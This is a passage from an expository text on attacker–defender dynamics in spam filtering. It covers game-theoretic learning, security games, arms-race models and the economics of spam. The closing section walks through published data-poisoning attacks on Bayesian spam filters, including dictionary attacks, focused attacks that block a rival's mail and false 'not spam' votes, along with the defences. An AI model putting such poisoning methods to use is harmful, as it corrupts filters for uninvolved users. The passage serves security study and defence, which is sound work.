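If neither side randomizes in the two-trick game, the spammer gets 0.2 as leader and 0.5 as follower. With mixed strategies, it gets 0.37 in either role. Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker can measure the other side's pace and choose to be faster or slower. They justify this by the data and computing power of large platforms. Any defender can choose to be slower, but it would struggle to be faster than an attacker who can rewrite a message in minutes.

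Being slow has one advantage against attackers who plan ahead. If the defender learns from every attack at once, an attacker may give up some profit now to teach the defender the wrong lesson. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, have the defender wait $D$ rounds before using what an attack reveals. If the attacker values a payoff one round later at $\gamma$ times its present worth, and no round pays more than 1, then misleading the defender can't be worth more than

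$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, so the attacker will sacrifice no more than that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same protection requires a delay of about 760 rounds, or two years of nightly retraining. The delay also postpones everything accurate the defender would learn, so it suits defenders who face impatient attackers.

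### What a planner can get from a no-regret learner

A side that knows how its opponent learns can try to steer that opponent, as well as choose how fast to adapt. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study how much a planner who knows both sides' payoffs can gain against an opponent who runs a no-regret algorithm. The planner could be an attacker who understands how a filter updates, or a defender who understands how spammers choose their tricks.

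Under mild conditions, the planner can get almost the Stackelberg value, which is its payoff as leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium. It does this by repeatedly playing the leader's mixture from that equilibrium, shifted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Every other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount per round, so a no-regret learner chooses those responses in a shrinking share of rounds.

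This guarantee is for one learner, but a defender usually faces many attackers. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, shows that it fails with two learners. In the counterexample, two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The planner earns 0 from the first outcome and 1 from the second. The learners can settle on the first outcome forever without regret, which leaves the planner with 0 instead of 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that allows for learners whose choices are correlated.

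Whether a planner can get more than the Stackelberg value depends on how the opponent learns. Many common algorithms are mean-based, which means that they almost always play an option whose past total is close to the best. With $\sigma_i(t)$ for what option $i$ would have earned in the first $t$ of $T$ rounds, the condition is

$$\sigma_i(t) < \sigma_j(t) - \gamma T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{play } i] \le \gamma$$

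where $\gamma$ here is a tolerance that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based when its learning rate suits the number of rounds.

Deng and colleagues give a small game in which the planner can lead such a learner and earn more than the Stackelberg value. Each cell shows the planner's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.01 replaces a small quantity in the original.

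| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the learner to choose Right while the planner plays Bottom. But if the planner commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the planner loses 2. If the planner commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response gives the planner more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

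Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The learner has been playing Left, and the planner has earned about zero. Once the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle now earns 1 per round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its deficit of 500. The learner therefore stays on Right, and the planner earns 2 per round for about 495 rounds, or nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

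The learner ends with almost no regret, because it earned about 0 and no fixed option would have earned more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the same point about this example and concludes that such learners are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable. Still, the learner missed about 495 points by ignoring Middle in the second half.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure that does catch this mistake. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one option with another, where each option can have its own replacement:

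$$\text{SwapRegret}_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_{\pi(i_t)}(t) - r_{i_t}(t)\big]$$

Here $i_t$ is the option played in round $t$, $r_i(t)$ is what option $i$ would have earned, and $\pi$ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each option. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned 1 more in each of about 495 rounds. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret per round goes to zero.

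Deng and colleagues prove that a planner facing such a learner can beat the Stackelberg value only by an amount per round that shrinks to zero. We can see why by grouping the rounds by what the learner played. Over the rounds where it played Right, the planner's play averages to some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, because otherwise the learner would have swap regret. So in each group of rounds, the planner does about as well as a leader who commits to that group's mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

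*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds the converse, that every no-regret algorithm a planner can't manipulate must also have no swap regret. A standard method converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so a defender could in principle get this protection without starting over.

The protection can take a long time to arrive, however, because even a small swap regret can be exploited. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which an average swap regret of $r$ lets the planner earn $r/\varepsilon$ per round, for any $r$ up to a small number $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an average swap regret of only 0.005 lets the planner earn 0.5 per round. The protection also doesn't always extend to groups of learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player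 Games* (2026), two learners try to match the planner's choice of 0 or 1, and the planner wants them to differ from each other. The learners compute the same probabilities but draw independently, so they sometimes differ, and the planner can manipulate the pair even though neither learner has swap regret.

A no-swap-regret learner may also earn a lower payoff than it could. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game where equilibrium requires randomizing, at least one of two no-swap-regret players would do better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception because committing first brings no advantage there.

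The two-trick spam game is safe from this kind of exploitation for two reasons. Each side has only two options, and with two options low regret implies low swap regret. The only possible swaps are always playing A, always playing B, and exchanging A and B, and the regret for the exchange is the sum of the regrets for the other two swaps. The game is also zero-sum, so whatever the planner earns above the value of the game counts as regret for the learner.

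Even so, a zero-sum planner can try to collect that regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies when a planner can do this against follow-the-regularized-leader. The planner's possible gain over $T$ rounds is on the order of $1/\eta$ or $\eta T$, whichever is larger, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Setting $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ limits this gain to about $\sqrt{T}$. A defender who never lowers the learning rate may lose an amount proportional to it in every round.

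Exploitation beyond the value requires at least three options and payoffs that don't sum to a constant, and many real systems meet both conditions. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites a result that a seller in an auction can extract almost the entire welfare from a mean-based buyer. Deng and colleagues reduce finding the best plan to steering the learner's running totals, one for each option, but leave open how to compute that plan.

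### Leading an opponent whose payoffs are unknown

All this assumes the planner knows what the learner wants. A defender rarely knows what a spammer gives up by using a disguise, and has to find out by watching how the spammer responds.

When an opponent best-responds at once, each mixture the defender tries reveals one best response, and in many games a moderate number of such trials is enough to find a good commitment. A learning opponent takes longer to respond, so Brown and colleagues have the defender hold each mixture until the learner's behaviour shows its best response. How long that takes depends on the learner's memory. If the learner weighs its whole history, each trial has to outweigh all the earlier ones, so the total number of rounds may have to grow by a constant factor with each trial. If the total doubles each time, twenty trials take about a million rounds.

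Some learners, such as online gradient descent, have low regret over every stretch of time, not only over the whole game. They have to adjust soon after the planner changes mixtures, so the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of trials. If each trial took 100 rounds, twenty trials would take 2,000.

Brown and colleagues also construct games with $M$ actions in which a planner can approach the Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in $M$, but needs exponentially many rounds against one particular mean-based learner. A long memory thus makes an opponent hard to study, though it also let the planner exploit the learner in the Top and Bottom game.

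An opponent can also hide its payoffs deliberately. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that have the same payoffs for the planner but different payoffs for the learner. For any method the planner chooses, there is a no-regret learner that makes the planner fall short of the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. Knowing that the learner has no regret is therefore not enough to lead it, even when the planner has narrowed the learner's payoffs to two possibilities. Brown and colleagues require the learner's regret to be low at every point during play, which makes it harder for the learner to hide its payoffs.

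Zhang and colleagues show that a planner with more information can succeed by estimating the learner's payoffs in a vanishing share of the rounds and then committing. The planner should stay a little inside the region where the learner prefers the desired response, because a small error at the boundary could lead the learner to choose a different response. They show how to get such an estimate either when the learner has two options and each update improves its payoff, or when the planner knows the learner's update rule and step sizes. A defender who wants to lead spammers isn't told their update rules, so it has to guess both their payoffs and how they update.

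### Security games against a changing set of attackers

A defender may also face a different attacker every round. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has too few guards for all the targets and commits to a probability of protecting each one. The attacker observes these probabilities and attacks the target that offers the greatest expected gain. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles airport police have used algorithms for this problem, but the algorithms require information about what attackers want.

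Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, replace the single known attacker with a sequence of attackers, each belonging to one of $k$ known types. An adversary picks the sequence in advance, and the defender doesn't know it. The benchmark is the best fixed set of probabilities in hindsight, given how each attacker would have responded to it.

Standard no-regret methods don't apply directly, because there are infinitely many possible sets of probabilities and a tiny change can send an attacker to another target. But the space of probabilities divides into regions within which each attacker type's choice of target stays the same. Within a region, the defender's payoff changes linearly, so the best point is at a corner (or just next to one, if an attacker breaks a tie against the defender). The defender can therefore run a standard no-regret algorithm on a finite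 list of these points.

Total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, and like $T^{2/3}$ if the defender sees only which target was attacked. Ignoring other factors, bringing regret down to 0.01 per round takes 10,000 rounds in the first case and a million in the second. Both bounds also grow with the number of targets and types.

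To guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time, the defender needs the list of possible attacker types to be limited in advance. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a game in which the defender has one guard and three targets, and loses 1 whenever an attacker chooses target 1 or 3. Each attacker chooses the harmless target 2 only if the probability of guarding target 1 falls within a certain interval. The next attacker's interval is one half of the current one, picked at random. The defender guesses the wrong half half the time, so the expected loss over $T$ rounds is $T/2$. A probability inside the last interval would have made every attacker choose target 2, with no loss. New types of attacker can therefore keep the defender's regret growing in proportion to time, even if the defender learns exactly who attacked after every round.

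Advance signs of which type of attacker is coming can help a defender. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) shows how a leader can learn a good policy when the context of a round helps predict the follower's type.

With a limited list of types, a defender can still fail by learning in too predictable a way. The obvious method is to count how often each kind of attack has occurred and play the best strategy for those frequencies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, construct a sequence that defeats it. There are two targets and two types of attacker, and an attacker may strike one target or both. Two of the defender's strategies matter. Strategy A always protects target 2, while strategy B protects it two-thirds of the time and target 1 otherwise. The defender's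 payoffs are:

| Attack | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 strikes one target | −1/4 | 7/12 |
| Type 2 strikes one target | −1/4 | −1/12 |
| Either type strikes both | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The attacks repeat every six rounds: a single strike by type 2, two double strikes, a single strike by type 1, and two more double strikes. Either strategy, used throughout, earns 2.5 per cycle, so their totals are equal at the end of each cycle. Within the cycle, the lead keeps switching to the strategy that is worse against the next attack. The opening single strike puts B ahead, so the defender plays B against a double strike, when A is better. The double strikes then put A ahead before the single strike by type 1, against which B is much better. That strike puts B ahead for the last two double strikes.

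The defender earns at most 1.92 per cycle, at least 7/12 less than either fixed strategy would earn. This shortfall recurs in every cycle, so regret grows linearly. A second construction also produces linear regret, using one type of attacker that varies only how many targets it strikes. Its cycle lasts 13 rounds, and the defender's shortfall is at least 9/4 per cycle.

The attackers in these constructions can follow a fixed timetable without watching what the defender learns. But someone has to set the timetable, and attackers who each pursue their own profit have no evident reason to follow it. The danger is greater when one opponent controls many attacks and wants to harm the defender.

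The remedy is again to be less predictable. Chen and colleagues add random noise to the counts before computing the best strategy, which keeps expected regret from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$. For a game of this size, with one attacker per round, their bound is about $19.6\sqrt{T}$. This bound falls below the counting defender's loss only after roughly 40,000 rounds, but the actual regret may be much lower than the worst-case bound. They also achieve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when the defender sees only how many attacks hit each target, improving on the $T^{2/3}$ rate from 2015, and prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

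Changing strategy less often can also help the defender. One algorithm that fits the 2015 framework keeps the same probabilities for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds at a time, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds it would keep them for about 100 at a time. Balcan and colleagues point out that this gives attackers time to observe the defence and settle on their best response, so the defender can learn from their behaviour even if their first reactions are erratic.

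## What keeps an arms race bounded

In a contest where attackers can also invent new moves, each new trick may take more resources than the last. In the long run, both sides can stop changing their strategies, or they can cycle back to old moves, as the two learners in the spam game did. They can also escalate, each answering the other with new moves that require more resources.

### Telling the patterns apart

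You can't tell which of the three patterns is occurring from the share of spam delivered. If filters and spammers improve equally fast, the share stays flat, just as it would if neither had changed. Biologists have the same problem with bacteria and phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that comparing only bacteria and phages from the same date can hide how much both have adapted. Researchers therefore run time-shift experiments, in which they freeze samples and later test phages from one date against bacteria from earlier and later dates.

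A mail provider that keeps its old filters and old spam could run the same test. The three patterns would look roughly like this:

| Pattern | Today's spam against older filters | What attackers spend |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | Gets through about as often as against today's filter | Steady |
| Cycling | Gets through more or less often, depending on which trick the old filter was set against | Goes up and down |
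| Escalation | Gets through more often the older the filter | Keeps rising |

The spending column matters because a filter may miss any trick it hasn't seen before, even if the trick cost no more than the last one. Testing today's filter on old spam is less informative, since the filter may have trained on it.

*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that phages on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier in the season, which suggests cycling. In the laboratory, time-shift experiments more often find escalation. Distinguishing the two also requires a long enough record, because the rising half of a slow cycle looks like escalation, according to *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*.

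### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied arms races between nations. To apply it here, let $x$ be what attackers spend on evasion and $y$ what defenders spend on filtering. Then

$$x' = ay - mx + g, \qquad y' = bx - ny + h$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending, and $m$ and $n$ measure how strongly the cost of its own spending holds it back. The constants $g$ and $h$ represent motives that don't depend on the opponent, such as the profit in spam or customers' demand for clean mail.

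Spending stops changing where both rates are zero, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{ah + ng}{mn - ab}, \qquad y^* = \frac{bg + mh}{mn - ab}$$

To see whether spending returns to this point after a disturbance, write $u$ and $v$ for the distances from it. They follow $u' = av - mu$ and $v' = bu - nv$. Solutions that change like $e^{\lambda t}$ must satisfy

$$\lambda^2 + (m+n)\lambda + (mn - ab) = 0$$

The two roots add up to $-(m+n)$, which is negative, and their product is $mn - ab$. They are always real, because the discriminant is $(m-n)^2 + 4ab$. Both are therefore negative, and the race settles, exactly when $mn > ab$. If $mn < ab$, one root is positive and spending grows without bound. Because the roots are real, this model can't produce a cycle.

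If attackers spend one more unit, defenders end up spending $b/n$ more, and attackers respond by spending another $(a/m)(b/n)$. The race stays bounded if this further increase is less than one unit.

With $m = 0.5$, $n = 0.4$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, $mn$ (0.20) exceeds $ab$ (0.12), so the race is stable. If $g$ and $h$ are both 1, spending settles at 8.75 for attackers and 11.25 for defenders, compared with 2 and 2.5 if neither side reacted to the other. Doubling $a$ and $b$ raises $ab$ to 0.48, and spending then doubles about every 2.8 units of time. Even a bounded race can be ruinous. Raising $a$ and $b$ by only 25% from their original values keeps the race stable, but spending settles at 62 for attackers and 80 for defenders.

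Nobody appears to have published estimates of these coefficients for spam or malware. Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the equations don't specify what they refer to, so nobody can estimate or test them without first adding an interpretation. In security, researchers would also need to know what criminals spend. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares past incidents with a different model, a game with costs, benefits and a probability that defence succeeds. In the game's most likely stable outcome, attackers always attack and defenders always defend.

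### The Red Queen and unequal stakes

Richardson's runaway race has no ceiling because the burden of each extra unit never rises. In living things, it often does. Biologists usually start from a 1973 paper by Leigh Van Valen, described in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022). Van Valen found in the fossil record that a group's risk of extinction stays about the same however long it has existed, even though one would expect species that keep adapting to become safer.

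Van Valen explained his extinction law by proposing that a species' predators, parasites and competitors adapt too. This is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) quotes Van Valen's description of a "perpetual motion of the effective environment". The extinction law is disputed, and Solé notes that climate and geology may matter more over long periods.

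Two opponents can keep adapting to each other without escalating forever. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolved alongside a phage. At first the bacteria became resistant to more and more phages, and the phages became able to infect more and more bacteria. Resistance also reduced the bacteria's fitness in other ways, and as these losses accumulated, the bacteria responded less and less. In this experiment, the growing losses were enough to end the escalation, and the two went on changing without either becoming stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the same pair fluctuated this way from the start.

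Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), list several possible outcomes of a race. One side may drive the other to extinction, one or both may reach an optimum, or the race may cycle without a stable end. They also proposed the life-dinner principle to explain why one side might be ahead. A rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner, so selection should favour fast rabbits more strongly than fast foxes.

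It took 45 years for someone to check the argument formally, and it turned out to be easy to overturn. In the first model of McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, let $p$ be the share of attacks that end in a kill. Their formulas for the strength of selection can be rearranged as

$$S_{\text{prey}} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{deaths from this predator}}{\text{all prey deaths}}, \qquad S_{\text{predator}} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{deaths from failed hunting}}{\text{all predator deaths}}$$

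If foxes cause 20% of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 60% of fox deaths, selection is three times stronger on foxes, even though losing a single chase is far worse for the rabbit. If foxes caused all rabbit deaths and hunger caused all fox deaths, selection on the two would be equal. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a rabbit seldom meets a fox, which McLean and colleagues call the rare-enemy principle.

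By analogy, attackers and defenders adapt in response to how much of their fortunes depends on the contest, rather than what one attack costs. A full-time spammer's whole income depends on getting past filters, while spam is one expense among many for a mail provider. An antivirus company, like the spammer, depends on the contest for its income. The analogy is loose, though, since people can plan ahead and copy each other's tricks.

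### Programs that evolve against each other

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) ran an open-ended contest between programs under controlled conditions, using the 1984 programming game Core War. In Core War, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code and its own.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. Within each round, the search grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they touched, then kept the best in each group so that one early success didn't crowd out other approaches. The round's champion then joined the opponents that the next round's warrior had to beat.

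As a baseline, they ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 modifications per round. Together the resulting warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each was a specialist that beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 contests over many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. Later champions beat or tied more of these opponents than earlier ones did. Champions from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The changes in behaviour got smaller from round to round, partly because each new champion is a smaller part of a growing list of opponents. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

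They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Training against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of cycles by 77%. This supports the advice, drawn from game-solving methods, to keep old opponents in the training mixture.

The experiment is less informative about what limits real attackers. Warriors earned points for surviving and outlasting others and lost none for being complicated or hard to find, and old champions never adapted. These conditions are closer to those of the laboratory bacteria with plenty of food than to those of the bacteria in soil.

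### When adapting stops paying

For most spammers the cost is money. Suppose a new trick costs $C$ to devise, earns $r$ a day after running costs, and works for $T$ days before the filter catches up. Devising it pays only if

$$rT > C$$

A spam trick that costs $2,000 to develop and earns $500 a day has to work for more than four days to make a profit. If the defender always responds within three days, up to three days of spam still gets through, but the spammer loses at least $500 on every new trick and has no reason to develop another.

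When both sides adapt twice as fast, average delivery stays the same, as described earlier. But if each new trick costs money, the spammer has to pay twice as often for the same income, so the faster race favours the defender as long as the defender's own updates are cheap.

Filters shorten $T$ and raise $C$. The defender can also try to lower $r$, what spam earns once it arrives. In a breakdown by Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studies the spam business, direct costs take 70.8% of revenue, indirect costs 12.8% and profit 16.3%. If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs are fixed, sales would have to drop by about 56% before such a business lost money. A new charge of about a sixth of revenue would also eliminate the profit.

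The inequality also applies to attackers who break AI safeguards for profit, and a later section covers what that costs them.

### A bottleneck outside the filter

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam from the link to the payment to find where spammers' income was most vulnerable. Between August and October 2010 they collected 968.9 million web addresses from spam, using feeds from outside partners and infected computers they ran themselves. They visited sites covering 98% of these addresses and picked out the shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Forty-five sales programmes ran these shops and paid spammers a commission, typically 30–50%.

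The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Of these, 76 were authorized and 56 went through, and 49 of those orders arrived. By working with the company that issued their payment cards, the researchers could see which bank had taken the money for the shop.

Each sale needed a domain name, a web host and a bank. One Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could buy another domain for under a dollar and easily find a new host. Only 13 banks had handled the 76 authorized purchases, and three served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. That figure assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true with two small exceptions. A new bank account took days or weeks to set up, and the researchers found no intermediary who would provide one in less than five days.

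In the four months after the study, many programmes changed banks, but nearly always to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. They expected that test purchases could update such a blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks, which would reverse the attacker's usual advantage.

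### What happened when card networks acted

Card companies and brand owners soon tried a version of this. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required the banks that served them to carry out more checks, and raised its fines. Brand owners could make a test purchase and complain to the card network. The network then warned the seller's bank, which had to contest the complaint or stop the sales to avoid escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012).

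*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect. Over two years, the researchers and their earlier collaborators attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. A seller who lost an account could lose weeks of business and the revenue the bank was holding back. Banks often held 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, so a seller with sales of a million dollars a month could have up to about $600,000 at risk.

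Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining systematically. Until then, four banks had handled the payments for 13 software programmes. Three of those banks disappeared from the data, and the programmes switched among eleven new ones. One of the three had collapsed in an unrelated banking scandal, so the complaints don't explain the whole disruption. But McCoy and colleagues also saw many more refused orders after the complaints began, and they describe the result as the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales paid for by card.

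Campaigns against the pharmacies were less careful and did less damage. Some programmes closed and others took up riskier ways of getting paid, but many switched banks, moving from Azerbaijan and Latvia to Mauritius, Georgia and China. Sellers began to evade this defence as spammers evade filters. They also got better at spotting test purchases, so they may have refused some orders because they suspected the researchers had placed them. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, the summary of a later talk, describes intermediaries who specialized in keeping card payments open for sellers of counterfeits.

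Payment pressure later partly worked against vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. Researchers posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of vDOS and similar services, and PayPal seized the accounts and their balances. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that vDOS's monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 in the month before this began and fell to just over $20,000 in its last full month of revenue. The service also accepted bitcoin, which PayPal could not seize.

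## Poisoning a filter through its training data

A defender who retrains quickly gives attackers less time to profit from a new trick. But some of the retraining data come from the attackers, which gives them a chance to poison the next filter. This can affect every message the filter sorts, including mail between people uninvolved in the attack.

An attacker may want to get spam through, make the filter so unreliable that its users switch it off, or block particular legitimate messages, such as a rival company's bid for a contract.

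An attacker can poison the training data through the content of messages, their labels, or the selection of messages for training. A message can contain words that skew the filter's training even if the defender labels it correctly. The attacker can also use hijacked accounts to report spam as legitimate. If the defender retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker can get a message into the training set by designing it so that the current filter misclassifies it.

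### Correctly labelled spam that does harm

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the defender correctly labelled every attack email as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it occurs in the two kinds of mail:

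$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of spam messages in the training set and $N_S(w)$ is the number of those that contain the word $w$, while $N_H$ and $N_H(w)$ are the same counts for legitimate mail. A score near 1 indicates spam. The filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value. It then combines the scores farthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, into one number for the message. By default, it classes the message as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

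The attack email contains most of a dictionary. It really is spam, so the label is right, but the filter counts the label against every word in the email. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker adds 101 of these emails. Before the adjustment for rare words, the scores change as follows:

| Where the word occurred before the attack | Score before | Score after |
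|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legitimate messages, 200 spam | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 50 legitimate messages, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 3 legitimate messages, no spam | 0 | 0.97 |

The scores of common words barely change, because 101 more appearances add little to their existing counts. The scores of rare words, such as technical terms from someone's job, change the most, and these words are often the best evidence that a message is legitimate.

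Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public archive of 92,189 emails, using training sets of 10,000 messages. Their most effective practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, because these include slang and common misspellings that dictionaries leave out. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. These errors made the filter useless to its owner, though the attack hardly changed how it treated spam.

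The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails are very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they would have made up about three quarters of the text. A defender who limited the size of training messages would have noticed them. Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this.

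The focused attack needs less text because it aims at one expected message. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from a customer sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and its employees. The customer's filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and sends the real bid to the spam folder. In the experiments, the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, its classification changed in 60% of cases. So few correct guesses can work because the spam scores of guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. There were only 20 target messages, so these percentages are rough.

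### Two defences and what they cost

Nelson and colleagues' first defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. They train a small filter on 20 messages, train another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compare the two on 50 test messages. They repeat this five times with different samples and reject the new message if it causes too many errors.

Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence requires a lot of computation, because screening 10,000 incoming messages means training at least 50,000 small filters. It failed completely against the focused attack, which damages the classification of a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the damage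 doesn't appear in tests on old mail.

The other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. If an attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, spam may still score higher, and new thresholds could separate the two. The defender trains the filter on half the data and uses the other half to choose the thresholds. In a preliminary test, the filter no longer classed any legitimate mail as spam, though it was unsure about a moderate amount of it. It was also unsure about almost all the spam, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so users would have had to sort the spam by hand.

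### Doubts about poisoned words

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, had reviewed the evidence on Bayesian filters, which learn from word counts as SpamBayes does, and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". He noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters said poisoning didn't work, while those selling other kinds said it did. He had an interest too, as a member of the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian filter.

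Much of his evidence is about evasion, because he also used "poisoning" to mean adding innocent words to disguise spam. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. A better method used web beacons to find out which copies had arrived. But it took 10,000 messages to one person to find a small set of useful words, and blocking remote images stops the method.

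Graham-Cumming also tried a true poisoning attack. A word's spam score can depend on the share of all spam that contains it, so an attacker can lower the scores of known spam words by flooding the filter with spam that contains none of them. He sent one-word messages, each with a different meaningless word, to a filter that automatically learned from its own verdicts. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each spam message delivered. The flood also made the filter slightly better at recognizing legitimate mail. A defender can prevent the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records.

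These results don't contradict those of Nelson and colleagues, who tried to get legitimate mail blocked, because Graham-Cumming tried to get spam delivered in his own experiments. His review includes one study with an aim like theirs. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

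The review also cites Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining defeats disguises made of innocent words, even if the new training data contain the disguised spam. Retraining works by raising the spam scores of the added words, which also makes the filter more likely to flag legitimate mail that contains them. A dictionary attack exploits this side effect on a large scale.

But an ordinary spammer has little reason to exploit it. A ruined filter helps the spammer only if its owner turns it off, and then every other spammer benefits too. Nelson and colleagues ran their attacks on archived mail and reported no case of spammers using them. The focused attack has a more plausible motive, since a company that blocks a rival's bid keeps the whole benefit.

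### False votes at mail providers

Attacks on labels provide better evidence of poisoning in practice. Large mail providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these votes to update their filters. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at one large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to receive their own spam and vote "not spam" on it, so that the provider would take longer to block the computers sending it. Unlike a dictionary attack, this mainly helps the spammer who carries it out.

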